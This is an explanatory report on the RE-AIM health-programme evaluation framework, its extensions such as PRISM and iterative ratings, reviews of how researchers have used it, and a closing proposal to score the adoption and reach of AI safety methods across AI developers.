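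To make partial use easier, Glasgow and Estabrooks rewrote the framework in 2018 as questions beginning with who, what, where, how, when and why. One of their examples is the Children's Health and Activity Modification Program, the obesity programme mentioned earlier:

| Question | Dimension | Answer for the children's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who was it for, and who took part? | Reach | It was for children aged 8 to 14 with obesity. Participants resembled the small city's population in race, household income and employment. |
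| What were the benefits and harms? | Effectiveness, and maintenance in individuals | Children lost a significant amount of weight and kept it off for six months after the programme. |
| Where did it run, and who delivered it? | Adoption | It ran at a university and a YMCA community centre, with 26 staff. |
| How consistently did staff deliver it, with what changes and at what cost? | Implementation | Staff delivered over 90% of the strategies, at a cost of about $140,000 over two years. |
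| When was it fully running, and how long did it continue? | Maintenance in settings | The evaluators could not fully answer this, but all 26 staff agreed to run it again. |
| Why did it get these results? | All five | Participants reported that the children had fun, which took their minds off the hard exercise. |

Some of these answers are weaker than they look. The evaluators compared participants with the whole city, but the programme was only for children with obesity. If obesity was more common in the city's poorer households, a group that matched the city on income would have included too few poor children. The answer to "where" leaves out the organisations that could have run the programme but did not, so it doesn't give an adoption rate. The staff's willingness to repeat the programme is a good sign, but it would still need funding.

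### Choosing the dimensions in advance

Glasgow and Estabrooks accept partial use of RE-AIM as long as a team specifies in advance which outcomes matter most and explains why it included some dimensions and left out others. Readers can then tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. The rule also makes it harder to hide bad results. For example, a team might measure all five dimensions, find that 4% of eligible patients joined, and publish only the large benefit to those who did. If the team had named reach as a priority beforehand, readers would ask for the missing figure.

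Which RE-AIM dimensions to prioritise depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. According to Harden and colleagues, adoption may matter less than reach and effectiveness when a single organisation delivers a programme from one central office. When an organisation spreads a programme of known effectiveness to many sites, adoption and fidelity may matter more than measuring the effect again. They also distinguish the dimensions a team tries to improve from those it only measures. For example, a team bringing a diabetes prevention programme to YMCA centres might try to increase adoption, check how consistently the centres deliver the programme, and only record participants' weight loss.

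Existing data can make it affordable to evaluate more RE-AIM dimensions. Harden and colleagues give the example of a health system that refers patients with diabetes to exercise programmes. Its electronic records could provide the number and characteristics of the patients, the number of referrals, and the changes in activity patients report at check-ups. Finding out whether patients went to an outside gym would cost more, so the health system might leave it out. Using the records still costs money, because somebody has to extract the data, remove patients' names and run the analysis.

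Glasgow and Estabrooks think it is feasible to go through all the RE-AIM questions when planning a programme, but difficult to report results on every dimension without research funding. For example, a clinic that can't afford a two-year follow-up can still plan for maintenance by deciding who will run the programme when the grant ends.

### Rating, changing and rating again

Teams can also use RE-AIM to steer a programme that is already running. Glasgow, Battaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation, and maintenance (RE-AIM) framework*, describe a repeating cycle, which they call Iterative RE-AIM:

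1. The team agrees on what each dimension means for its programme.
2. Each member privately rates every dimension twice, once for its importance at this stage and once for progress so far, using actual data where possible.
3. A facilitator summarises the ratings and shows the gap between importance and progress for each dimension.
4. The team discusses the gaps, chooses one or two dimensions, and decides what to change.
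5. Staff make the changes and check the short-term results. The team repeats the cycle, about every one to two months.

Private ratings give a nurse as much say as the project's director, at least until the discussion starts. The limit is one or two dimensions because staff have other work.

Glasgow, Battaglia and colleagues (2020), in *Making Implementation Science More Rapid*, had tried an earlier version with five projects in the US veterans' health system. One project used automated calls to ask heart patients about their health before and after a procedure, and another trained clinicians to treat chronic pain. The other three coordinated care for veterans who had been in hospital or an emergency department. Between four and ten people per project filled in the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages across the five projects were:

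| Dimension | Importance | Progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 4.22 | 2.78 | 1.44 |
| Effectiveness | 4.41 | 3.14 | 1.27 |
| Maintenance | 3.65 | 2.69 | 0.96 |
| Adoption | 4.31 | 3.40 | 0.91 |
| Implementation | 4.07 | 3.26 | 0.81 |

Reach had the largest average gap, and four of the five teams chose to work on it. But teams did not always choose the dimension with their own largest gap. The emergency department team chose reach, although its gap was 1.12 for reach and 1.88 for implementation. In the pain project, reach and adoption tied for the largest gap at 1.50, and the team chose adoption and effectiveness. One member explained that the project couldn't reach veterans until it had reached their clinicians. The teams used the ratings to start a discussion, and some then chose differently because they knew what had to happen first.

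Their plans were modest and specific. Two teams planned training sessions to explain their programme to staff at community hospitals, and one of them also planned to review its exclusion criteria. About six weeks after most of the planning meetings, the researchers interviewed each project's leader and coordinator. On average, they rated the usefulness of the process at 4.25 out of 5 and how fully they had carried out their plans at 3.88. Four teams said it was too early to judge progress, and the fifth team's project had stalled because a partner had left.

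This is reasonable evidence that busy teams can fit the process into two one-hour meetings, but not that the process improves programmes, because the teams did not repeat their ratings and there was no comparison group. The people who ran the meetings had also developed the method and collected the feedback, which may have made the feedback more favourable.

Asking what is important "at this stage" can also encourage teams to postpone maintenance. Four of the five projects had not yet reached that phase, and teams rated maintenance lowest in importance on average. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that facilitators remind teams to plan early for sustainability.

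A hospital in Colorado later ran the cycle with much better data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its doctors wanted colleagues to examine patients' lungs with portable ultrasound at the bedside, so that fewer patients would need scans in the radiology department. The team built a display of reach and adoption that updated from patient records every 48 hours. Twice a month for a year, four doctors reviewed the display and interviews about what was stopping their colleagues from using ultrasound. They added new ways to encourage its use and dropped those that weren't working.

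Teams elsewhere mostly relied on impressions. In a programme to control high blood pressure in Guatemala, men took part at a much lower rate than women, but the team decided it could do little about reach in the short term. It concentrated instead on delivery and on whether clinics had medicines in stock. When the pandemic made travel difficult, it let patients collect more than a month's supply and send relatives to pick it up. Setting reach aside was probably a sensible use of limited time, but a team that does so in every cycle may never deal with men's low participation.

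Even with good data, it is hard to tell whether a change worked. If enrolment rises after a clinic rewrites its invitation letter, the cause may be the letter, a new receptionist or the end of the holidays. Glasgow and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this problem. A programme with 20 clinics could test the new letter at ten of them, chosen at random, before using it at all 20, but a single clinic cannot do this.

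### PRISM and the causes of a result

A gap in the ratings shows a team where its programme is weak but not why. RE-AIM's developers had this problem in their own studies. *The Application and Evolution of the Practical, Robust Implementation and Sustainability Model* (Glasgow, Trinkley and colleagues, 2024) reports that results differed between conditions even when the same staff delivered the same intervention in the same way. Differences between patients explained some, but not most, of this variation.

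In 2008 Feldstein and Glasgow published PRISM, which keeps the five RE-AIM outcomes and adds four domains of context that may influence them. The earlier example of ten towns shows how an evaluator could use these domains. Only three of the ten clinics agreed to run programme B, the short talk with a nurse and a follow-up call, and RE-AIM gave no reason for the refusals. PRISM suggests four places to look:

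| Context domain | What it covers | Possible reason for refusing programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics of recipients | Patients, staff, managers and their organisations | The clinic has only one nurse. |
| Recipients' perspectives on the programme | Whether they find it useful, feasible and compatible with their work | Doctors expect patients to resent the advice. |
| Implementation and sustainability infrastructure | Staff roles, resources, training and monitoring | Making the follow-up calls is nobody's job. |
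| External environment | Policies, guidelines, payment rules and community influences | Insurers don't pay for calls by nurses. |

In PRISM, "recipients" include the staff and organisations that receive a new programme, as well as its patients. Burden means perceived burden, which can differ from person to person. A manager may consider a five-minute call trivial while the nurse who has to make 20 a day does not, so the evaluator needs to ask both.

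The remedy depends on which reason is correct. A grant for more nurses would help the first clinic in the table but would not change the doctors' minds at the second. Changing the payment rules might bring in several clinics at once, but no clinic could do that itself.

Glasgow and colleagues have since added questions about context to the rating cycle. Their survey has 15 questions about RE-AIM outcomes and six about how well the programme fits its context. Before launch, team members rate how likely each outcome is, and later they rate how far the programme is achieving it. An online version called iPRISM collects and charts the answers.

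In San Diego, two health centres serving poor communities used such a survey for a programme to increase bowel cancer screening. Some staff thought the question about individual adoption made no sense because they could not opt out, so the researchers added a "not applicable" option. Infrastructure and external environment received some of the lower ratings. The centres and researchers then discussed how to pay for the programme after the study and how to include patients without health insurance, whom the programme had left out.

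PRISM lists possible causes, but an evaluator still has to find out which of them made a difference. *A citation analysis and scoping systematic review* (Rabin et al., 2022) identified 180 articles that used PRISM to some degree and 23 studies that had built it into their design. According to Glasgow and colleagues, only two of the studies reported how the context domains related to RE-AIM outcomes. Surveys alone may not show which causes made a difference, because people who know that a programme is failing will probably rate its fit with the clinic as poor. Low ratings of fit would then be correlated with failure even if poor fit had not caused it.

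### Trials close to ordinary practice

Drake (2026) describes using PRISM within a randomised trial of a programme to prevent adolescent pregnancy. She argues that trials often focus on effectiveness and neglect information about how people use a programme in ordinary settings. Two other tools help researchers judge and report how far a trial's results will apply elsewhere.

Researchers use PRECIS-2, the Pragmatic Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary, to rate how close a trial's design is to ordinary practice. They score nine features of the design from 1 (ideal conditions) to 5 (ordinary care), including who is eligible, what resources delivery requires and how much freedom staff have. The hospital trial in which respiratory therapists counselled smokers would score higher for staffing than the earlier one with a specially hired counsellor, because the therapists already worked there.

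In their 2019 review, Glasgow and colleagues recommend combining PRECIS-2 with RE-AIM. PRECIS-2 describes a trial's design, while RE-AIM records what happened when people and organisations had the chance to take part. A trial could score 5 for eligibility on PRECIS-2 by admitting every smoker at 50 ordinary clinics, and still enrol only 3% of them. The low participation would then make the result hard to apply elsewhere, even though the entry criteria would not. *National Working Group on the RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework* describes one project, on physical activity for patients with spinal cord injuries, in which reviewers used both tools. The project led to a new form for extracting data from studies, which suggests that combining the tools takes some work.

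The second tool is an expanded version of the CONSORT diagram, the flow chart in which researchers report how many people they assessed, enrolled, followed up and analysed. The expanded diagram starts earlier, with settings and staff, and continues after the study ends.

Suppose researchers consider 60 clinics, exclude 20 that lack electronic records, and invite the other 40. Ten agree, and 30 of their 50 nurses take part. The ten clinics have 2,000 eligible patients, of whom 600 join the trial and 540 complete it. A year after the funding ends, four clinics still run the programme.

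The usual diagram would show only the patients. Readers could calculate that 30% of eligible patients joined and 90% of participants completed the trial, which both look good, but they could not see that three-quarters of the invited clinics refused or that six of the ten that took part had since stopped. The expanded diagram includes these numbers, the reasons for taking part or declining, and how participating settings and staff differed from the others. Researchers can fill in most of it from existing records, but someone has to contact the clinics again after the trial.

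### Laws and regulations

Governments can rarely test a law in a randomised trial, and withholding some protections from a control group would be unethical. Jilcott and colleagues adapted RE-AIM for policies in 2007. They start by asking whose health the policy should improve, who has to pass it, who has to comply and who enforces it. For example, a seat belt law should improve the health of people in cars, who also have to comply with it. The state government passes the law, and the state government and police enforce it.

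Adoption here means passing the law or deciding to introduce the policy, including setting aside resources for enforcement. An evaluator can calculate an adoption rate if 50 states each decide whether to pass a law, but a rate means little when a single national agency decides for everyone. Implementation covers the enforcement and compliance that have to happen repeatedly afterwards. Under a law on child car seats, the police have to keep checking, and parents have to buy the right seat, install it correctly and use it on every journey.

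Jilcott and colleagues apply this to an American rule that has required food manufacturers since 2006 to list trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, on nutrition labels. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the rule, and implementation depended on manufacturers changing their labels and the FDA checking them. For effectiveness, an evaluator would look first at sales of products containing trans fat, then at how much trans fat people ate, and much later at heart disease. The evaluator would also check whether manufacturers had replaced trans fat with something else harmful.

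Jilcott and colleagues measure reach by dividing the number of people who read nutrition labels by the number who buy or eat American food products. This works if the labeling rule helps only by informing shoppers. But a manufacturer might remove trans fat to avoid listing it, which would also benefit people who never read labels. Counting only label readers would then understate the rule's reach, perhaps by a lot. Evaluators therefore need to know how a policy is supposed to work before choosing the numerator.

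Some policies protect people without any effort on their part. When a government requires mills to add folic acid to grain, everyone who eats the flour gets it. Such policies can reach far more people than programmes that people have to join, but evaluators still need to check who is left out. A law requiring pavements in new housing developments, for example, does little for people who can't afford to live there, so Jilcott and colleagues suggest also requiring repairs to pavements in older and poorer areas.

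Laws can also be easier to maintain than programmes, since they often stay in force until somebody repeals them, but this persistence can be a drawback. Jilcott and colleagues point to American farm subsidies, which were meant to protect small farmers but came to favour a few very large farms. Such a policy would count as a success if maintenance were measured only by a simple continuation rate.

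### What clinical and community users reported

In *RE-AIM in the Real World*, Kwan, McGinnes and colleagues (2019) looked at how people use the framework outside research, in projects meant to improve local health services. They emailed 95 people and conducted 17 interviews, 16 of which each covered a single programme.

The number of programmes, out of 16, that considered each dimension was:

| Dimension | In planning | In evaluation |
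|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 12 | 15 |
| Adoption | 11 | 14 |
| Reach | 9 | 14 |
| Effectiveness | 7 | 15 |
| Maintenance | 6 | 13 |

Kwan and colleagues suggest that planners paid less attention to effectiveness because they had chosen programmes already supported by good evidence. That would not explain the low figure for maintenance. At least seven programmes evaluated maintenance but had not considered it in planning. By the time they evaluated it, it may have been too late to find a permanent budget or make the work part of someone's job.

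On a scale from 1 to 5, users rated every dimension at least 4.2 for ease of understanding, but only 3.1 to 3.7 for ease of getting data, with maintenance scoring lowest. Some did not know how many people were eligible, so they could not calculate reach. Others found that electronic health records were not designed to produce the figures they needed.

The high ratings for understanding are hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which users complained of "fuzzy boundaries" between dimensions. One user could not tell when a person stops being an adopter and becomes an implementer. Jilcott and colleagues' distinction for laws, between adoption as a single decision and implementation as a repeated activity, helps here too. Users may well have found the definitions clear until they had to apply them to a particular staff member.

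These users were probably more enthusiastic and better informed than most. Kwan and colleagues found many of them through personal contacts and people who already worked with RE-AIM. Ten of the 16 programmes' representatives came from universities, and four interviewees were co-authors of the paper. Even with this much help, they struggled to find a denominator, and a small clinic will probably find it harder.

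Interviewees wanted more examples from ordinary projects, and permission to measure only what mattered to the people they worked with. They also asked the developers to include in RE-AIM both context and the factors that help or hinder adoption, implementation and maintenance. PRISM had done this in 2008, but few users seem to have heard of it.

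## What reviews and data show about RE-AIM in use

Kwan and colleagues interviewed only a few people, most of whom viewed RE-AIM favorably. Three systematic reviews cover many more users, but only those who published in journals.

Gaglio, Shoup and Glasgow (2013), in *The RE-AIM framework*, reviewed 71 articles from 1999 to 2010. D'Lima, Soukup and Hull (2022), in *Evaluating the Application of the RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework*, updated that work with 157 articles from 2011 to 2017. Glasgow is one of the framework's developers, while D'Lima and colleagues are outsiders at two London universities. Both teams counted the articles that reported each dimension:

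| Reported in the article | 1999–2010 | 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| Effectiveness | 77.5% | 84.5% |
| Adoption | 75.3% | 89.7% |
| Implementation | 90.1% | 90.3% |
| Maintenance | 71.8% | 77.4% |
| All five | 62.0% | 69.0% |

(The later percentages are out of 155, because two articles did not say which dimensions they used.)

Between the two periods, the number of RE-AIM articles rose from about 6 a year to 22, but coverage of the dimensions changed little. By a rough calculation, only the increase in coverage of adoption is clearly larger than chance would explain. Maintenance was the least covered dimension in both periods. Still, the table suggests that researchers who use RE-AIM usually measure most of its dimensions.

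### Why the figures look so good

Reviewers who code trials item by item get much lower figures. De Moel-Mandel and colleagues found that the 27 studies of digital heart programmes described earlier reported only 11% of the maintenance items.

How the studies were selected explains part of the gap. De Moel-Mandel and colleagues chose studies by topic, whereas D'Lima and colleagues searched for the term "RE-AIM" and so found researchers who had already decided to write about its five dimensions.

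The method of counting probably explains more. An article can count as reporting a dimension if it says almost anything about it. D'Lima and colleagues also picked 15 of their articles at random and checked them for specific items, and most of the counts fell sharply:

| Dimension | Articles that evaluated it | A basic item within it | Articles that reported the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 14 | Participation rate with a valid denominator | 7 |
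| Effectiveness | 11 | Result on a primary outcome | 6 |
| Adoption by settings | 11 | Share of invited settings that took part | 2 |
| Adoption by staff | 9 | Share of invited staff that took part | 2 |
| Implementation | 13 | Percentage delivered as planned | 0 |
| Maintenance in individuals | 3 | Primary outcome at least six months after the programme | 1 |
| Maintenance in settings | 9 | Whether the programme was still running at least six months later | 7 |

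One of the 15 articles, about training nurses in palliative care, counts as covering all five dimensions although it contains no results on maintenance. None of the 15 gave the percentage of people or settings that the researchers excluded.

The sample had only 15 articles, so a count of two is compatible with a true share of about 2% to 40%. The table is therefore better evidence of a large drop than of its exact size.

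Coding single articles can also underrate how fully a trial has been reported. A paper on Tobacco Tactics, the stop-smoking programme that hospital nurses delivered, left out effectiveness because an earlier paper had reported it. In their 2015 review, Harden and colleagues found that trials described in several papers reported 7.9 items on average, compared with 5.8 for trials described in one.

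Many grant applications also name the framework without fully using it. In *What Does It Mean to "Employ" the RE-AIM Model?*, Kessler, Purcell and colleagues examined 42 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that named RE-AIM. Fewer than 10% proposed thorough measures for all five dimensions. Missing data can't explain this, because the applicants had not yet collected any.

*NIH Investment in HIV and Implementation Science* (2026) reports that 77 of 226 NIH awards for HIV implementation research cited RE-AIM. The article incorrectly expands the acronym as "Reach, Evaluation, Acceptability, Implementation, Maintenance". The E and A stand for Effectiveness and Adoption.

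### Reasons for partial use

RE-AIM's developers accept leaving out a dimension if researchers explain why. D'Lima and colleagues read 15 articles closely and found that six left out at least one dimension. They state in their abstract that five of the six gave no justification, but their table of quotations supports a count of four. Two of those four did explain why they included the dimensions they chose, and the other two gave no explanation at all.

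The two articles that justified their omissions gave sensible reasons. One was the Tobacco Tactics paper. In the other, on physical activity in primary schools, the researchers wrote that earlier studies had already established the programme's efficacy. Readers can check such a reason and may disagree with it, since a programme that worked in one group of schools could fail in another.

All these articles predate the detailed advice on partial use that the developers published in 2018 and 2019. Researchers may now better explain why they use only part of the framework, but D'Lima and colleagues doubt it, because so little had changed since the 2013 review, which had already recommended giving reasons.

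### What the programmes achieved

Harden and colleagues went beyond counting mentions and averaged the programmes' results. Their review covers 82 interventions described in 101 articles:

| Result | Average | Interventions with data |
|---|---|---|
| Participation among people exposed to recruitment | 45% | 45 |
| Adoption among settings invited | 75% | 33 |
| Adoption among staff invited | 79% | 12 |
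| Share of the programme delivered as planned | 82% | 21 |

These averages may be poor forecasts for planners. Participation ranged from 2% to 100%, so the 45% average is a weak guide to what a new programme should expect. The average adoption rate leaves out 49 of the 82 interventions, and researchers had less reason to publish the figure if most clinics had turned them down. If those 49 had an average adoption rate of 40%, the average for all 82 would be 54%. Researchers also tend to invite settings they expect to agree, so the rate among all suitable settings could be lower still.

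The effectiveness results looked even better. Of the interventions that properly reported a behavioural outcome, 89% had a positive result. But Harden and colleagues counted any change in the hoped-for direction as positive, however small.

The data were too sparse to average maintenance in settings. Twenty-eight trials reported whether the programme was still in place, and in 16 of them it was. If every programme with no information had stopped, the continuation rate for all 82 programmes would be 20%, and if every one had continued, it would be 85%.

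Harden and colleagues also checked which dimensions researchers had tried to improve. About 60% of the trials tested ways to increase effectiveness, but only 3% to 5% tested ways to increase reach, even though reach was the dimension they reported most accurately. This seems a missed opportunity, since average participation was under half.

### Complete reporting and successful apps

*Evaluation of mobile health applications using the RE-AIM model* (Jorge, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies, with 14,823 participants in total, and checked them against a list of 31 RE-AIM items. The average study reported 19.4 items, or 63%. This score measures how much the studies reported, but it is easily mistaken for a measure of how well the apps worked. Nineteen of the 21 studies reported a participation rate, but only eight reported the time or money required.

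Such a list scores studies on how thoroughly they report, so a study of an ineffective intervention can still score well. Suppose an app attracts 3% of eligible patients, does not improve their health, and is dropped by every clinic within a year. A study that reports all of this carefully could score 31 out of 31.

Jorge and colleagues state that their percentages describe reporting, not clinical success, but they don't always interpret them that way. Pooled across studies, the percentages were 67% for reach, 52% for effectiveness, 70% for adoption, 68% for implementation and 64% for maintenance. They took the 52% as a sign that not all the apps had helped people, and their conclusion credits the apps with broad reach and good acceptance.

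The product of those five figures, 11%, is not a meaningful estimate of how much of their potential health apps achieve, because none of the five is clearly a share of patients or clinics.

Another problem is that their headline figure, an "overall adequacy" of 88%, can't be an average of the dimension scores, because none was above 76%. The 63% is a better summary of how complete the studies' reporting was.

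### Ratings from 348 users of iPRISM

RE-AIM's developers had little data to test their assumptions about how the dimensions relate to each other until recently, when they began to get some from iPRISM, the online version of their survey. Glasgow, Ford and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing PRISM context domains and RE-AIM outcomes*, analysed answers from 348 people who had used the free tool between January 2023 and January 2025. They posted the study as a preprint in October 2025, and a journal published it in June 2026, according to Manansala (2026), in *Original Article*.

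Users rate their programme's likely outcomes and its fit with its context by answering the survey's 21 questions on a scale from 1 to 6. Every dimension except implementation also has an equity question, about whether the result will be similar or representative across groups.

Glasgow and colleagues wrote down 11 hypotheses in advance, and the data fully or partly supported seven. They expected users to rate equity below general success, and users did so on all four dimensions. The gap ranged from 0.16 points for reach to 0.36 for adoption (3.90 against 4.26). Users were apparently more confident that a programme would do well overall than that it would do equally well for everyone. The team also correctly predicted that infrastructure would be the lowest-rated context domain.

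The label "partly supported" sometimes overstated the evidence for a prediction. For example, maintenance was predicted to have the lowest average of the five dimensions, but it averaged 4.26 and reach averaged 4.22.

Several of the failed hypotheses concern whether users can tell the dimensions apart. Glasgow and colleagues expected the highest correlation to be between ratings of reach and adoption, and the lowest between reach and effectiveness, since measures that strengthen a programme's effect often put people off joining. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) Both correlations were 0.53. Across all pairs of dimensions, correlations ranged from 0.48 between adoption and maintenance to 0.67 between reach and implementation.

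The team expected correlations of 0.3 or lower between the three parts of implementation (fidelity, adaptation and cost), but found correlations of 0.46 to 0.53.

Glasgow and colleagues suggest that users may answer from a general impression of their programme without distinguishing sharply between the questions, which seems likely. Suppose a clinic drops its entry criteria, so twice as many patients join but the average benefit falls. An enthusiastic manager could still rate both reach and effectiveness at 5. Ratings like these would correlate even though the actual results had moved in opposite directions, so the study can't show whether wide reach and strong effects go together.

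### What a self-rated likelihood can show

Almost half the users (45%) were still planning their programmes, so their ratings were forecasts. Users may also mean different things by a rating of 4 for reach.

Members of the same team often disagreed. Among 127 members of 22 teams, the median intraclass correlation for the RE-AIM questions was 0.23, so 23% of the variation in ratings came from differences between teams and the rest from differences among colleagues rating the same programme. Averaging the answers of six colleagues would raise the share due to differences between teams to about 64%, but 155 of the 348 users answered alone.

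Disagreement between raters can help a team choose what to discuss. A nurse who rates adoption at 2 may know something that the project's director, who rates it at 5, does not. Disagreement is a much bigger problem for anyone who uses one person's rating as a measurement. Clinicians gave higher ratings than other users on all 18 items compared, often by about half a point, so a programme's score could depend on who filled in the form.

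Ratings were also lower among people delivering a programme than among those planning or sustaining one. Glasgow and colleagues attribute this to the obstacles that appear during delivery. Another possible reason is that failed programmes never reach the sustaining stage, so they don't lower the ratings there. Each user answered once, so the data can't separate these explanations.

Glasgow and colleagues recommend comparing ratings with actual results in a large project with objective data. For example, if 40 clinics rated their likely reach before starting the same programme, researchers could check the ratings against enrolment six months later. Ratings that predicted enrolment would be an easy way to spot low reach early. Even if the ratings didn't predict enrolment, teams could still use them to start a discussion.

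### Outside criticism and the developers' replies

In 2020 Esmail and colleagues, who were reviewing a range of frameworks, described RE-AIM in four ways that its developers disputed. Glasgow and colleagues replied to each point. The figures from D'Lima and colleagues help to judge who was right:

| Description of RE-AIM | Developers' reply | Evidence from published use |
|---|---|---|
| It is purely quantitative. | Researchers have used it with qualitative methods for at least a decade. | 96 of 157 articles used qualitative methods, alone or with numbers. |
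| It is only for evaluation. | Planners have used it for almost 15 years. | 149 of 157 articles used it only for evaluation. |
| It treats all dimensions as equally important. | Users should consider all five, then prioritise. | 6 of 15 articles left out at least one dimension. |
| Its time limits are arbitrary. | The 1999 paper set fixed periods, but later work varies them. | 1 of 15 articles reported a primary outcome six months or more after the programme. |

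The developers are clearly right on the first point. On the second, Esmail and colleagues were wrong about what the framework allows but close to right about how researchers use it, at least in published work. Teams that plan with RE-AIM may not write articles about it. The argument about time limits matters less than it seems, because few researchers follow participants for even six months.

Holtrop and colleagues published a longer reply in 2021, covering 13 "misconceptions". They collected these by polling the working group that promotes the framework, and did not count how common each one was. Several, such as the claim that implementation means only fidelity, accurately described the 1999 version, so a critic who relied on that version was out of date but had not misread it.

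The developers are less convincing on the complaint that the dimensions have "fuzzy boundaries". Holtrop and colleagues answer that the framework takes some study, and they restate the definitions. But experienced people struggle too. Harden and colleagues' team included veteran RE-AIM coders, yet its members agreed only 76% of the time when they first coded the same four articles. Agreement rose above 80% after they discussed the definitions. In the close reading by D'Lima and colleagues, both articles that calculated the share of settings taking part reported it under reach, although it belongs under adoption. Better guidance would probably help, but the confusion is too persistent to blame on careless readers alone.

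D'Lima and colleagues had planned to apply the 2013 review's detailed criteria to all 157 articles, but found that Gaglio and colleagues had not defined the criteria precisely enough for two people to code them consistently. They read only 15 articles closely, both for this reason and because their team shrank. The imprecise definitions also make it hard to tell whether detailed reporting has improved since 2010.

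The full list of criteria is also hard to meet. One of the 15 articles evaluated a heart-health programme for women in Pennsylvania. Its researchers had received funding just as they were about to spread the programme, but they still did not meet all 34 criteria and could not examine maintenance in individuals. Holtrop and colleagues reply that projects with little or no budget have used RE-AIM successfully by picking one or two valuable measures. That is good advice for a small clinic, but it means that two evaluations using RE-AIM may have no measure in common.

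Of the 157 articles, 147 came from rich countries. An evaluator in a country without complete patient records or registers of clinics may find it much harder to get the denominators. D'Lima and colleagues ask researchers in poorer countries to report how useful the framework is there.

### Whether RE-AIM makes programmes better

Nobody appears to have compared similar programmes run with and without RE-AIM, so there is no good evidence that using the framework improves results. The reviews can't fill this gap because every programme in them used RE-AIM. The 89% success rate in Harden and colleagues' review might have been the same without the framework, and D'Lima and colleagues did not collect results. The five veterans' projects that tried the rating cycle had no comparison group either.

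*Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest thing to a test, a randomised trial that compared a commercially available computer alert with one designed using PRISM. *Applying Implementation Science to Advance Electronic Health Record–Driven Learning Health Systems* describes what appears to be the same trial. The PRISM alert recommended a beta-blocker, a heart drug, for certain patients with heart failure. Researchers randomly assigned 28 primary care clinics to this alert or a comparison for six months.

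Even if the new alert performed much better, that would not show how much PRISM had contributed. The designers also held focus groups with patients and clinicians, tested the alert repeatedly and followed general principles of good design, all of which a competent team might have done without a framework.

The same uncertainty applies to other implementation frameworks. *Prospective application of theoretical implementation frameworks to improve health care in hospitals*, a 2023 systematic review, begins by noting that little is known about whether they improve hospital care or patients' health.

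Researchers could run a fair trial of RE-AIM by recruiting 60 clinics that were about to start the same stop-smoking programme and randomly assigning half to plan it with RE-AIM. The other half would get the same number of planning meetings with an equally skilled facilitator, but no framework, so that extra planning time couldn't explain any benefit. After two years, the researchers would count lasting quitters as a share of all eligible smokers, including those who never joined the programme.

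RE-AIM can also fairly be judged by its original aim of better reporting, and here the evidence is mixed. In Harden and colleagues' review of RE-AIM users, 55% of interventions had an accurate participation rate for individuals and 40% had an adoption rate for settings. In the early review by Dzewaltowski and colleagues' group, the figures were 76% and 16%. The two teams used different standards, so the fall from 76% to 55% may only mean that Harden and colleagues were stricter. The rise from 16% to 40% is more promising, because stricter coding would have pushed it down. But the rise may not be due to RE-AIM, since researchers who already cared about settings were probably more likely to choose the framework.

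## Scoring AI safety methods on reach across developers

Nobody appears to have published a RE-AIM score for an AI safety method, a technique that makes an AI model less likely to cause harm by accident or to help someone cause it on purpose. The mapping below, which treats AI companies as the settings, is therefore a new and untested proposal.

Health researchers already apply RE-AIM to AI products, but they treat health services as the settings. *Integrated Implementation Strategies to Promote the Use of AI-Assisted Diagnostic Software* (Liao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) evaluates efforts to promote lung-screening software in China. *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* describes a 2025 pilot, guided by RE-AIM and PRISM, in which Stanford Health Care tested a tool that drafts comments on patients' test results. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation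 of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google, cites RE-AIM when noting the many barriers between a potential benefit and its impact, but it scores AI answers on accuracy, safety and usefulness instead of using RE-AIM.

The nearest work is probably *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which proposes judging mental-health AI on validity, reliability, implementation and maintenance. For a therapy chatbot, implementation includes whether people use it as intended, and maintenance includes whether the benefit lasts. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* also reviews 135 papers, half of which relied only on standard technical metrics. The proposal is for judging individual tools, so it doesn't cover how many AI companies adopt a given safety method.

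AI safety research in general has a similar gap, as health promotion did in the 1990s. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 93.8% relied on automated metrics, while 0.8% (about 17) drew on deployed systems.

### Developers as settings

A developer is a company or group that trains and releases AI models. It decides whether to use a safety method, much as a clinic decides whether to offer a stop-smoking programme. Its engineers are the staff who have to make the method work, and the individuals are the people who use the model or are affected by its use.

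| Dimension | For an AI safety method |
|---|---|
| Reach | The share of AI use that the method covers |
| Effectiveness | The change in harm under ordinary use, including side effects such as blocking harmless requests |
| Adoption | The share of developers, and of engineering teams within them, that agree to use the method |
| Implementation | How consistently the method runs, with what changes, and at what cost in computing and staff time |
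| Maintenance | Whether the benefit lasts and developers keep the method in later models |

"Reach across developers" therefore describes adoption. Saying that a safeguard has "reached three companies" repeats the mistake of the manager who reported 45 participating companies as the reach of her stress-management course.

Evaluators should calculate a separate adoption rate for engineering teams, as they do for clinic staff. For example, a safety team might build a filter for the company's chatbot, but the team behind its coding tool might leave it out because it slows the tool down.

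The individuals reached are harder to define than in a clinic. A safeguard that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice protects the user, but one that stops a user from writing scam messages protects strangers who may never have used AI. Nobody can list those strangers, so the share of AI use that a safeguard covers is a more practical measure of reach than the share of people it protects.

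### Nine developers and one safeguard

Suppose nine developers offer chatbots, and three of them adopt a filter that blocks requests to write scam messages. Adoption is 3/9, or 33%. These three serve 70% of all users, and the filter covers 80% of their traffic. The other 20% comes through older products that the engineers have not updated. If users of all nine chatbots are about equally active, reach is 0.70 × 0.80, or 56% of all use.

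Suppose also that the filter halves the harm from the traffic it covers. If harm is spread evenly across all use, then:

harm averted = 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.28, or 28%

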